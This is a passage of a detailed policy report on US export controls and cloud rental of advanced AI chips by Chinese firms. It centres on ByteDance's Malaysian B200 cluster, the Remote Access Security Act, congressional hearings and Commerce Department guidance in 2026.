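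The third witness, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, focused on distillation, espionage and the security of American laboratories. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, cited an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. Because the estimate covers only computing power they own, it would leave out ByteDance's cluster, which is rented.

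According to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (2026), Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about distillation and safety regulation, and other Democrats raised Anthropic's Mythos model, manufacturing jobs and chip packaging. Chan and Alperovitch mentioned computing power in their answers, but the Democrats' account includes no exchange about Chinese companies renting it.

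### The Super Micro case and the March letters

The case Moolenaar focused on had also prompted the letters to Lutnick four weeks earlier. Prosecutors had accused Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, of conspiring with the company's general manager in Taiwan and an outside fixer to send servers to China. According to Alperovitch's summary of the indictment, the servers went through a front company in Southeast Asia. Moolenaar told the hearing that the conspirators had used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number labels, which they stuck on dummy servers so that inspectors would believe the real ones had never left Southeast Asia. He said the scheme would be the largest export control violation in American history.

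The committee's report includes a figure of $2.5 billion for both the Super Micro case and the ByteDance deal, but the two sums are unrelated. The first is roughly what the alleged Super Micro scheme had brought in from server sales since 2024, and the second is the estimated cost of the hardware that Aolani was going to install in Malaysia and rent out. Some lawmakers used a smaller number for Super Micro, about $510 million, for the servers that the defendants allegedly conspired to export to China.

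Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, wrote to Lutnick on 20 March that they were "alarmed about yet another case of large-scale chip smuggling" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). They listed earlier cases involving Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore. The case most like Aolani's was that of Megaspeed, a Singapore company spun off from a Chinese state-owned cloud business. Megaspeed had imported more than $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and was under investigation for possible export violations.

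Cotton and Huizenga were lead sponsors of the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. They asked Lutnick to start imposing such technical measures before Congress had passed the bill. They wanted the world's computing infrastructure "built on American technology", with chips exported at scale and smuggling kept in check.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, sent a harsher letter on 23 March. In the text published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they made three requests:

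- Lutnick should pause and review all active export licences for advanced Nvidia chips and servers going to China or to intermediaries in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore. BIS should not renew any until it had checked the users in person and Nvidia had strengthened its compliance programme.
- Future licence applications for sales to Southeast Asian intermediaries should contain binding commitments about the end user that outsiders could audit, and a proven breach should automatically cost the company its licence.
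- The department should find out whether Nvidia's leaders had made false or misleading statements about smuggling, and whether these had influenced licensing decisions.

The last request concerned Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who had told reporters in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Banks and Warren argued that BIS could no longer rely on assurances from executives with a financial interest in the result. They also doubted that Nvidia could police direct sales to China after failing to notice diversion through Southeast Asia.

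These requests might have affected ByteDance by accident. A freeze on licences would have delayed Aolani's cluster if any of its shipments needed a licence, but exports of Nvidia chips to Malaysia typically did not. Auditable commitments could have done more if BIS counted a cloud company as an intermediary and its tenants as end users, but the senators did not ask it to do so. They wrote that the alleged diversion "was not a gap in the rules" but apparently a deliberate evasion of them. ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani came closer to using a gap in the rules, and the companies had no need to hide it.

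Some of the senators' evidence pointed to that gap. They cited the Chinese engineers who had flown to Malaysia with hard drives as evidence that Huang should have known about diversion, but those engineers used the chips there and had no need to take them home. The senators also cited a rise of more than 3,000 percent in Malaysia's GPU imports in a single year. Smuggling through Malaysia would increase imports, but so would building data centres, including ones that rent to Chinese companies, and import statistics alone cannot separate the two.

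### Why the remedies differ

Smuggling advanced chips into China is already prohibited, so the government has to detect and punish it. It can inspect data centres, hire more investigators, raise penalties or require chips to report their location. Location checks would show the exporter, and possibly BIS, where to look, but Alperovitch stressed that they would not switch off a chip in the wrong country.

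None of these measures helps against an open rental. Location verification on Aolani's B200s would have correctly shown that they were in Malaysia. An inspector would have found the right number of genuine servers at the site, and a prosecutor would have had no offence to charge. To stop ByteDance from using the chips, the government would first have had to ban such use or at least require a licence for it.

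In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* on 11 June, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, recommended the Chip Security Act to address smuggling and the Remote Access Security Act to address renting. He told senators that Chinese companies could rent chips in Southeast Asia, the Middle East "or even Ashburn, Virginia", which has many data centres. He said the government had known about this for years and the Trump administration had undone a restriction from President Biden's last days without replacing it. Feith did not mention ByteDance or Aolani.

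He argued that when a Chinese company rents a chip abroad, "the compute and most of the strategic benefit flows to China". This is persuasive when the company trains a model in Malaysia, since it can then copy the finished model file to China. It is less persuasive when the machines answer questions from users in Brazil or Indonesia, because China then gains mostly the company's revenue and experience. ByteDance reportedly intended to do both.

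The United States also has more power to respond to renting than to smuggling, because a rented server stays with an owner who needs American chips and spare parts. BIS can put pressure on that owner later, while American rules can do little about a server that has disappeared into China. Renting is less dangerous in this respect, but only if the government is prepared to act. Even then, ByteDance would keep any model it had trained in the meantime.

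Smuggling and renting may have given Chinese companies similar amounts of computing power. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of about 660,000. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had cited a figure of 670,000 for the chips that Chinese companies could be renting from foreign clouds. The two numbers are probably close by coincidence, since both are uncertain and the range for smuggling is wide. But they give no reason to think that renting was a minor problem compared with smuggling, which received far more attention in the March letters and at the April hearing.

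The two channels also affect each other. The Select Committee observed that Chinese firms turn to evasion and deception where American law restricts them. A restriction on renting would probably encourage some of them to smuggle more or to rent under false names, which is a reason to tackle both channels together, as the committee proposed. So a rule on remote access would eventually need investigators too.

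### Questions to Lutnick and Kessler

On 22 April, six days after the committee published its report, Lutnick testified about his department's budget before a Senate appropriations subcommittee. "We are not selling our best chips to China under any circumstance," he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand* (2026). His statement was consistent with ByteDance's plan, because Aolani was buying the chips and they were going to Malaysia. The published accounts of the hearing contain no question from a senator about whether Chinese companies were using the best chips without buying them.

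The senators asked Lutnick about sales. Jeanne Shaheen said she had intelligence that top-quality chips were being exported to China, which Lutnick denied. Chris Coons asked about H200s, and Lutnick replied that the Chinese government had not yet let its cloud companies buy them. Chris Van Hollen raised the affiliates rule, a suspended measure that would extend export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a firm on the Entity List. ByteDance was not on that list, so the rule would not have affected it. Coons wrote to Lutnick again on 5 May and asked how many H200s the department had licensed and how many had been shipped (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026).

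Lutnick appeared before House appropriators on 23 April. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that he stressed that BIS aims to keep the highest-level chips from adversaries and said the administration continuously discussed "each and every product". He focused on products and enforcement, and again did not address who uses a lawfully exported chip.

At the start of June, Moolenaar and several Democratic senators commented on new BIS guidance, which dealt with sales to Chinese companies' overseas units rather than renting. Moolenaar returned to the issue of renting on 26 June, when he and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the Cloud Security Act. Gottheimer said in *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Representative Josh Gottheimer, 2026) that adversaries must not "dodge our export controls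 by simply renting what they can't buy". ByteDance planned to do exactly that, but the bill was designed for American providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would let them report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department without breaking the laws that protect customers' records. Reporting would be voluntary, although Moolenaar said that the bill would "require" providers to verify their users. The bill would have had little effect on Aolani, a foreign company whose tenant was not misusing the chips under the rules at the time.

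Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. According to Legis1, a service that follows Congress, members of both parties pressed him over weak enforcement and the stalled Entity List, and the hearing brought the first official confirmation of H200 shipments to China. The Office of Representative Young Kim (2026) says that Kim, a California Republican, asked whether Chinese companies could obtain American-designed chips through overseas subsidiaries that order them from contract manufacturers. Neither account includes a question about ByteDance, Aolani or remote access.

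Warren followed up on the manufacturing question in a letter to Kessler dated 17 July. She also asked for every letter or opinion since May 2025 in which BIS had told a company whether it needed a licence to ship advanced chips to businesses with Chinese headquarters or parents (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). These documents might have shown what BIS had told suppliers about selling to ByteDance. Her request probably did not cover advice about selling to companies like Aolani that rent chips to ByteDance.

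## The Remote Access Security Act

The bill the Select Committee endorsed in April would let BIS control the remote use of chips under the same law that governs their export. The House had already passed it, as H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. That was two months before the Journal reported on ByteDance's cluster, so the deal cannot have prompted the bill. Neither H.R. 2683 nor the Senate's version, S. 3519, had become law by early December.

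### A power to regulate remote access

H.R. 2683 would let BIS control remote access as well as the exports, re-exports and transfers it already controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Much of the bill's text, published in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), inserts "remote access" where the 2018 act mentions the other activities. BIS could require licences for remote access and punish violations much as it does for shipments. It could also bar offenders from using controlled items remotely or giving others remote access to them.

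The House text defines remote access as a "foreign person" using a network connection to access an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Without that determination, BIS could not require a license for the access under the bill.

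ByteDance's Malaysian plan fits most of this definition. B200s stay under US jurisdiction in Malaysia, ByteDance is a foreign company, and its engineers in Singapore would connect over the internet. But passing the bill would not have stopped the deal by itself. The Commerce Department would first have had to make the risk finding, inform two congressional committees of the planned regulation, and issue it. The committees could not have vetoed it. A licence would have been required for ByteDance to use the cluster only after those steps, and BIS could still have granted one.

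The definition also leaves out people who work beside the machines. It probably would not have covered the Chinese engineers who took hard drives to Malaysia in 2025 if they worked inside the data centre. If they worked from a hotel across town, whether it covered them would depend on how precisely BIS defined an item's "location".

### From the 2024 bill to the House vote

The House had passed an earlier version, H.R. 8152, on 9 September 2024. The Senate received it the next day and sent it to the Banking Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Its definition of remote access applied only to items on the Commerce Control List, the government's list of goods, software and technology that need special control. Its examples of dangerous uses included training AI models that could help people make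 weapons of mass destruction, accessing certain quantum computers and accessing hacking tools.

Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced H.R. 2683 in April 2025, with Texas Democrat Jasmine Crockett as co-lead. The original text, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act*, defined remote access without requiring a finding of risk and let the Commerce Secretary add "any other form of access" by regulation. The House removed that clause and added the risk finding before passing the bill. The final text still covers more items than the 2024 version because it is not limited to the Commerce Control List.

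The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 51 votes to 0. House leaders then brought it to the floor under a procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and requires a two-thirds majority. The four members who spoke all supported the bill, so the debate record doesn't show why 22 members voted against it.

Lawler argued that physical export controls did not cover remote access, so the Chinese Communist Party could use American technology through the cloud. Huizenga, who later wrote to Lutnick about smuggling, said, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." His argument extends the principle behind the headquarters test from buyers to users.

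Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, agreed about the gap but blamed President Trump for it. He said Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had taken steps against remote access, and that Trump had rescinded it without replacing it. Amo, who supported the bill, said it "demands that the administration act", but the text sets no deadline for a regulation and leaves the risk finding to the Secretary of Commerce. The decision to restrict rentals would therefore rest with an administration that Amo accused, in the same speech, of auctioning chips to the highest bidder.

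Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, told the House that its bill defined remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. But that phrase comes from the Senate version, and the House text covers any foreign person, including a German or Brazilian company. Baumgartner also gave the example of a Chinese firm renting a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data centre, for which the Commerce Department could require a licence. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), a press release from Senator Dave McCormick's office about the Senate bill, gives the same example in nearly the same words. The example fits ByteDance's plan well, though the Tencent and INF Tech rentals were already public by then.

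### How the Senate version narrows the scope

McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced S. 3519 on 17 December 2025 with Cotton and Coons. Wyden said countries should not be able to get around export bans "just by accessing servers over the internet". Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), gives BIS the same kind of power as the House bill but limits it in several ways.

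| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Services | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure services |
| User's location | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States and away from the item |
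| Finding of risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

ByteDance would count as a foreign person of concern under the Senate text. The definition covers companies that are located or headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, so ByteDance would still be covered if it rented through a Singapore subsidiary. An American company's subsidiary in Shanghai would also count because of its location. But the rule about the user's location could leave a gap. If ByteDance's AI teams in San Jose and Seattle logged in to the Malaysian cluster from there, their access would fall outside the Senate definition of remote access.

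The wording of the risk finding may matter more. "Could pose" allows the Secretary to act on a prediction, while "has demonstrated" suggests that there must be evidence from use that has already taken place. The Malaysian cluster was still a plan in March 2026, so the Secretary would have had to rely on what other people had done with similar chips. The Senate text gives examples of a demonstrated risk:

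- training AI models that make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, automate cyberattacks or evade human control;
- using tools designed mainly for offensive cyber operations;
- conducting surveillance designed mainly to undermine human rights.

The list does not include training a video generator. It is not exhaustive, and a general-purpose model might also have dangerous abilities, but the Commerce Department would find it harder to justify requiring a licence than under the House text. McCormick's press release made the test sound easier to meet, saying the department could require a licence if it determined that remote access was a risk.

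The Senate text is also limited to cloud infrastructure services, using a definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that sets technical standards. In "infrastructure as a service", a customer rents processors and storage and installs its own software. In "platform as a service", the provider also manages the machines and supplies the tools for building programs. In "software as a service", the customer uses a finished program over the internet.

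Aolani's lease of servers to ByteDance looks like the first of these. But IAPS warns that a company could train the same model on a managed platform, which the Senate text would not cover. Aolani could in principle have installed its own training software on the B200s and sold ByteDance access to the software. IAPS recommends adding platform services to the definition while still limiting it to the Commerce Control List. This seems sensible, because the chips, the customer and the resulting model would be the same either way.

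### What the bill would add to BIS's powers

The main argument for the bill is that it would give BIS clear authority over remote access. BIS had written in letters since 2009 that cloud service was not an export, so regulating it under the old law would conflict with the bureau's own position. A company could also challenge a regulation based on a new reading of "export" more easily than one based on a statute that names remote access.

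BIS showed in November that it could restrict many foreign rentals without the bill, by requiring licences for the chips. That weakens the argument for the bill in a case like ByteDance's, where someone has to ship B200s to Malaysia. But a licence requirement for shipping chips abroad doesn't cover a chip that an American cloud company installs and keeps in Virginia, even if its user is in Beijing. Both versions of the bill would let BIS regulate that user's access.

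The bill could also cover products other than chips. IAPS cites electronic design automation software, which engineers use to design chips, and AI models. The House text appears to cover software as a service, so BIS could control who may use an American model over the internet.

IAPS describes a case in which that authority was unclear. The Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic, an American AI company, in a letter that it needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals worldwide. The Secretary relied on controls meant for military-intelligence uses and users. It was unclear whether the letter covered people who used the models online without receiving a copy. Anthropic cut off access to the models, and IAPS infers that the company thought the letter did cover such use. The House text would give BIS a more direct power, but IAPS advises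 Congress to set that power's limits carefully.

### Objections and replies

No opponent spoke in the House debate, so the clearest objections come from trade lawyers and from supporters who want a narrower text. The Senate bill also has provisions addressing likely complaints from cloud companies.

CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a Crowell & Moring analysis by Wise and colleagues, warns that the bill "could significantly disrupt" cloud companies' compliance operations. If BIS used its new power, a provider that had never needed to ask a customer's nationality might have to find out who each customer was, who owned it and where its staff logged in from. The House text also covers access on a "negligent" basis, so a company could fear civil penalties for failing to check, even though the bill preserves the existing standard for criminal guilt.

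Identity checks lead to a privacy problem. The danger of a rental depends partly on what the customer does with the chips, and a provider can learn this only by asking or monitoring the customer. A rule that made providers responsible for how customers use the chips would encourage them to monitor everyone, including customers with no connection to China.

BIS could, however, write a rule that avoids most of this burden. Aolani would not have needed to inspect ByteDance's programs to know that a Chinese company was renting 36,000 chips. BIS could also exempt the thousands of small rentals, which would create most of the paperwork but provide little of the computing power that worries Congress. Neither version of the bill requires such an exemption, but the Senate text does require the Commerce Department to report within a year on how to protect applicants' privacy, reduce their compliance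 costs and speed up licensing.

A more serious objection is that the House text is too broad. It could apply to any foreign person using any item under US jurisdiction over any network, which might include a French company running ordinary business software on a distant server. IAPS warns that a bill drawn too broadly could give the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services". The Secretary must first find a serious risk, but "could pose" is a low standard and the Secretary alone applies it. The Senate's limits on items, users and services address the problem better.

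American cloud companies might also lose business to foreign ones if customers in countries such as India or Brazil feared future licence requirements. The Senate text requires the Commerce Department to tell Congress how any planned regulation would affect the American cloud industry's competitiveness. But the bill would apply to an item such as an Nvidia chip wherever it is and whoever owns it. Baker McKenzie's blog post *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that BIS could bring enforcement cases against both American and non-American parties. Moving from Amazon to Aolani would therefore not help a Chinese company avoid the restrictions as long as both providers used Nvidia chips.

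This reply works well for advanced AI chips because most of the best ones are American designs. It is weaker for ordinary software, where customers have more alternatives. It also depends on BIS being able to find out what happens in data centres abroad.

### How much computing power is at stake

IAPS, which supports the bill, bases its estimate of a 60 percent gain in China's computing power in 2026 on 670,000 rented H100-equivalents. That number comes from *The Substrate*, a publication that tried to estimate how much American computing power China was renting through the cloud. IAPS writes "at least 60 percent" in the body of its brief, but uses the more cautious "about 60 percent" in an endnote, where it makes the result conditional on the reports being right.

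The percentage also depends on how much computing power Chinese companies have without renting, which is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents according to IAPS's figures. The high end of the smuggling estimate Feith gave the Senate was larger, at 1.6 million. If smugglers brought in that many chips and Chinese AI companies could use them, 670,000 rented ones would add at most about 42 percent.

Measured by TPP, a B200 is roughly 2.3 times as powerful as an H100, so ByteDance's 36,000 B200s would be equivalent to about 82,000 H100s, or about an eighth of the estimated rentals. That is a large share for one customer at one site, but stopping this deal would have left most of China's rented computing power in place. A rule against all such rentals might not reduce China's total computing power by the full amount rented, since some companies would smuggle more chips or buy more domestic ones.

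### Campaigns for passage

Advocates were pressing the Senate before the ByteDance deal became public. On 20 February 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) sent Senate leaders a letter also signed by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations and representatives of two AI policy groups. The letter's main example was Tencent's rental of Blackwell chips from the Japanese cloud company Datasection. It also cited a *Financial Times* report that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under US sanctions for human rights violations, had used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers.

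ARI and the other signatories argued that commercial AI work in China quickly gains military uses. They cited a Georgetown University study of thousands of AI-related contracts from China's armed forces, which found that nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. This is good evidence that a civilian company may also supply the military, but neither the study nor the letter shows how many of the Chinese companies renting chips abroad do so.

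The letter described the bill's legal effect accurately: "The legislation does not create new export restrictions or impose new controls." Later supporters were less careful. On 17 June, FDD Action (2026), a foreign policy advocacy group, publicised a coalition letter asking Congress to include several chip measures in the annual defence bill. It presented the Remote Access Security Act as a way to restrict Chinese companies' cloud access and make American providers check their customers' identities. BIS might do both under the bill, but neither the House nor the Senate text requires it to.

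Eight days later, FDD Action published *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement that goes further and says foreign adversaries "can no longer reach" controlled technology as a result of the bill. The endorsement says companies controlled by the Chinese Communist Party have already used American chips through the cloud, but it doesn't name ByteDance or Malaysia. The IAPS brief doesn't name the deal either.

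The Select Committee's April report connected the deal to the bill, but it seems to have added little to the wider campaign. Advocates already had the Tencent example, which involved the same generation of chips and the same legal arrangement. In June, three months after the Journal's article, PolicySoup's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, still showed the Senate bill in the Banking Committee.

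### The annual defence bill

On 29 June, Lawler tried to pass the House text another way, by offering it as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so members often attach measures that might not get their own vote. The proposal, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would also require a yearly Defense Department report on how the Chinese military's cyber forces use AI and exploit access to American and allied chips.

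Other chip bills had priority in the Senate. Senators planned to include three of them in an amendment to their defence bill, according to a 15 July news report that the Office of Senator Jim Banks republished as *Tech* (2026): the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China; and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. The report did not mention the Remote Access Security Act.

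The chip bills gained support in November for a reason unrelated to ByteDance. House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus was growing for limits on chip exports, after allegations involving Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of spying for China. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip bills, apparently including the Remote Access Security Act.

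On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, publicly supported a group of chip bills for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). His support mattered because S. 3519 had been before his committee for almost a year. The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott had approved adding the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH acts to the NDAA, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed. The Remote Access Security Act was not one of the three, but according to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act now contained language, backed by McCormick, on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

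Part of McCormick's proposal may therefore become law as part of another bill. Congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defence bill by 4 December, so it was unclear whether the new language would ban some rentals directly or only let BIS require licences for them. It was also unclear whether the language would cover data centres in the United States, as both versions of the Remote Access Security Act would. If Congress does not pass H.R. 2683 or S. 3519 before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both bills will lapse, as the 2024 version did.

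## What the Commerce Department did from March to June 2026

The Commerce Department could already attach conditions to chip exports, so it did not have to wait for Congress before responding to ByteDance's plan. But neither the department nor the White House appears to have replied publicly to the Journal's report of 12 March, though an official may have made a comment that other outlets did not repeat.

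The department's silence is poor evidence that it approved of the deal, because it often said nothing about chip sales to Chinese companies. In February it did not immediately respond when *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* (Freifeld, 2026) reported on a possible licence for ByteDance. In May a spokeswoman declined to comment to Reuters on a list of Chinese companies that could buy H200s. Officials may have approved of the Malaysian cluster, disliked it but thought they had no rule against it, or disagreed among themselves. The documents that BIS issued before and after March are a better guide to its policy.

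### Conditions on a weaker chip

BIS relaxed its controls on 13 January, when it announced that it would consider applications to sell H200s to China case by case. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, said in the press release that selling the chip "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. President Trump had announced in December that the government would take 25 percent of the revenue.

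The conditions required an exporter to name remote users from China and seven other places, and to confirm that no military user or company on the Entity List would get remote access. If the Chinese buyer planned to rent the chips out, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wanted assurances about the models that customers trained on them. The buyer needed BIS's agreement to share a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with anyone the application had not disclosed. The exporter also had to describe the buyer's physical security and have an independent American laboratory test each shipment.

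Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, defended the policy at a hearing on 14 January by pointing to its "very specific controls" on remote access, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule*. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said at the same hearing that the ban on military use would be very difficult, "if not impossible, to enforce". If he was right, the conditions helped BIS gather information about Chinese users more than they helped it control them.

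ByteDance was one of the first companies the policy applied to. According to Freifeld's source, the government said in late January that it would approve a licence for ByteDance to buy H200s, but Nvidia had not accepted some of the terms, including the requirement to check customers as drafted. Nvidia replied that customer checks were "not the issue" and that the conditions had to be "commercially practical". It said it was an intermediary and could not accept conditions on its customers' behalf. On 10 February Lutnick told a hearing that Nvidia "must live with" the terms (Alper and Lawder, 2026, *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*). When asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the restrictions, he deferred to Trump.

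By mid-May the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Reuters. None had received any. Beijing was discouraging purchases to protect China's own chipmakers. The chips also had to pass through the United States so that the US government could collect its share, and some Chinese officials feared they might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

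The 36,000 B200s in Malaysia are equivalent to about 82,000 H100s. An H200 has the same total processing performance as an H100, so 75,000 H200s would have given ByteDance slightly less computing power. ByteDance needed a licence, customer checks, laboratory tests and Beijing's consent to get the H200s, but it could rent the B200s through a contract with Aolani.

The January policy applied case-by-case review only to chips going from the United States to China or Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' units elsewhere. ByteDance might therefore be allowed to buy H200s for a data centre in China but would probably be refused them for one it owned in Malaysia, even though it could freely rent more advanced Blackwell chips there.

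American officials have more control over a data centre in Malaysia than over one in China, which may justify stricter physical security rules for chips in China. That difference doesn't explain why BIS wanted to know where models trained on H200s would go but asked nothing about models trained on B200s in Malaysia.

### Possible reasons for leaving rentals alone

BIS could have made suppliers accept similar conditions on chips going to foreign data centres. Tan noted in May that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration had used this authority, and suggested that this might be deliberate. The threat of cutting off cloud access gives Washington leverage, but it can carry out the threat only once. A cutoff might also push China to develop its own chips faster.

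When the United States extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and many other products. The two governments then suspended these measures for a year. Discussing H200s at the February hearing, Lutnick mentioned rare earths and magnets when he explained why such decisions belonged to the president. The same concern could have made officials reluctant to restrict rentals.

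Tan also suggests that cloud access might help American intelligence agencies watch Chinese AI developers. That explanation fits this deal less well, because the surveillance law he cites lets the government collect information from American cloud providers, and Aolani is not one. All his explanations are inferences from what the government did, and officials had not publicly given any of them as a reason for allowing ByteDance to rent Blackwell chips.

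### The draft rule withdrawn on 13 March

When the Journal published its article on 12 March, other agencies were reviewing a much broader draft rule on chip exports from the Commerce Department. A government website had listed the draft, called "AI Action Plan Implementation", as pending since 26 February. The department withdrew it on 13 March.

The draft was meant to replace the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had divided the world into allies with unlimited access to chips, a large middle group with limited numbers, and countries such as China that could have none. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) describes the draft as requiring American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. According to a document seen by Reuters, foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government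 to give Washington assurances. For 200,000 or more, the rule might have required the foreign country to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

Under the draft, Aolani's order of 36,000 chips would apparently have required government assurances, which Malaysia might have had to give. Whether those assurances would have stopped ByteDance from renting the cluster depends on what Malaysia had to promise. The published descriptions of the draft do not mention renting or Chinese tenants.

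There is no evidence that the withdrawal was connected to the ByteDance story, despite the timing. A US official told Freifeld only that the "supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft". A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration about how to promote American AI abroad while protecting national security. On 5 March, before the Journal's report, the department had said that it wanted to promote "secure exports of the American tech stack" and would not return to the Biden rule, which it called burdensome.

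The Biden rule still had no replacement. It had formally taken effect in January 2025, with companies due to comply from 15 May, but two days before that deadline BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. At Warren's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, found that the Biden rule was still legally in effect and that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

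The Biden rule contained a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips, so a shipment of B200s to Malaysia formally needed a licence. Companies shipped without one because BIS had said in a press release that it would not enforce the requirement. Aolani's suppliers were relying on that statement, and BIS could have changed its enforcement policy without waiting for a new law.

### The guidance of 31 May

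BIS narrowed its promise not to enforce the rule, though for a different kind of transaction. On 31 May 2026 it published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, which stated that the headquarters test still applied, so exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to the overseas units of Chinese companies.

The test dated from November 2023. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS moved the part covering the most powerful chips into the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement four months later, exporters could reasonably ask whether it was still enforcing the headquarters test. BIS wrote in the guidance that it had received such questions and that "the answer is yes".

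Under the 2023 version, an exporter needed a licence only if it knew that a chip was going to a Chinese-headquartered company. Since the move, the requirement has applied regardless of what the exporter knew, as the law firm Hogan Lovells points out in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. A company that sold B200s to a Malaysian buyer could now break the rule without realising that the buyer had a Chinese parent.

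BIS did, however, allow "bona fide" operators of data centres that already had such chips to keep using and servicing them "until further notice" if they otherwise followed the regulations. Hogan Lovells took this to mean that using the chips would not by itself violate General Prohibition 10.

### Two ways to put the same chips in Malaysia

If ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, ordered 36,000 B200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, the seller would need a licence under the May guidance. The chips would never go to China, but Spring's ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Under the January policy, BIS would presumptively refuse the licence. *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, an alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, names Malaysia as a place where a Chinese-owned recipient would still trigger the licence requirement.

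If Aolani orders the same chips, installs them in the same building and rents all of them to ByteDance, ByteDance's engineers can do the same work as in the previous case. The seller has to ask where Aolani and its parent are headquartered. Reports of the deal do not identify a Chinese parent, and Aolani keeps the chips. On these facts, the headquarters test does not apply, and BIS was still not enforcing the general requirement for shipments to Malaysia.

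The result would change if Aolani were secretly a Chinese company's subsidiary, because Aolani itself would then fail the headquarters test. It would also change if Aolani later sold the racks to Spring instead of just renting them out, because the sale would be a transfer within Malaysia to a Chinese-owned company.

The guidance is ambiguous in the same way as the November rule. It covers chips "for" Chinese-headquartered entities, which could be read broadly to include Aolani's chips. Greenberg Traurig also advises exporters to consider where the "end user" is headquartered, not just the immediate customer. But the firm does not discuss cloud tenants, and elsewhere in its alert it describes the test as applying to the company that receives the chips.

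BIS probably did not mean the guidance to cover tenants. The text does not mention cloud services, renting or remote access, which would be a strange omission if BIS wanted to restrict such a large and well-known business. Covering tenants would also be harsh on sellers, who could violate the rule because of a tenant they had never heard of.

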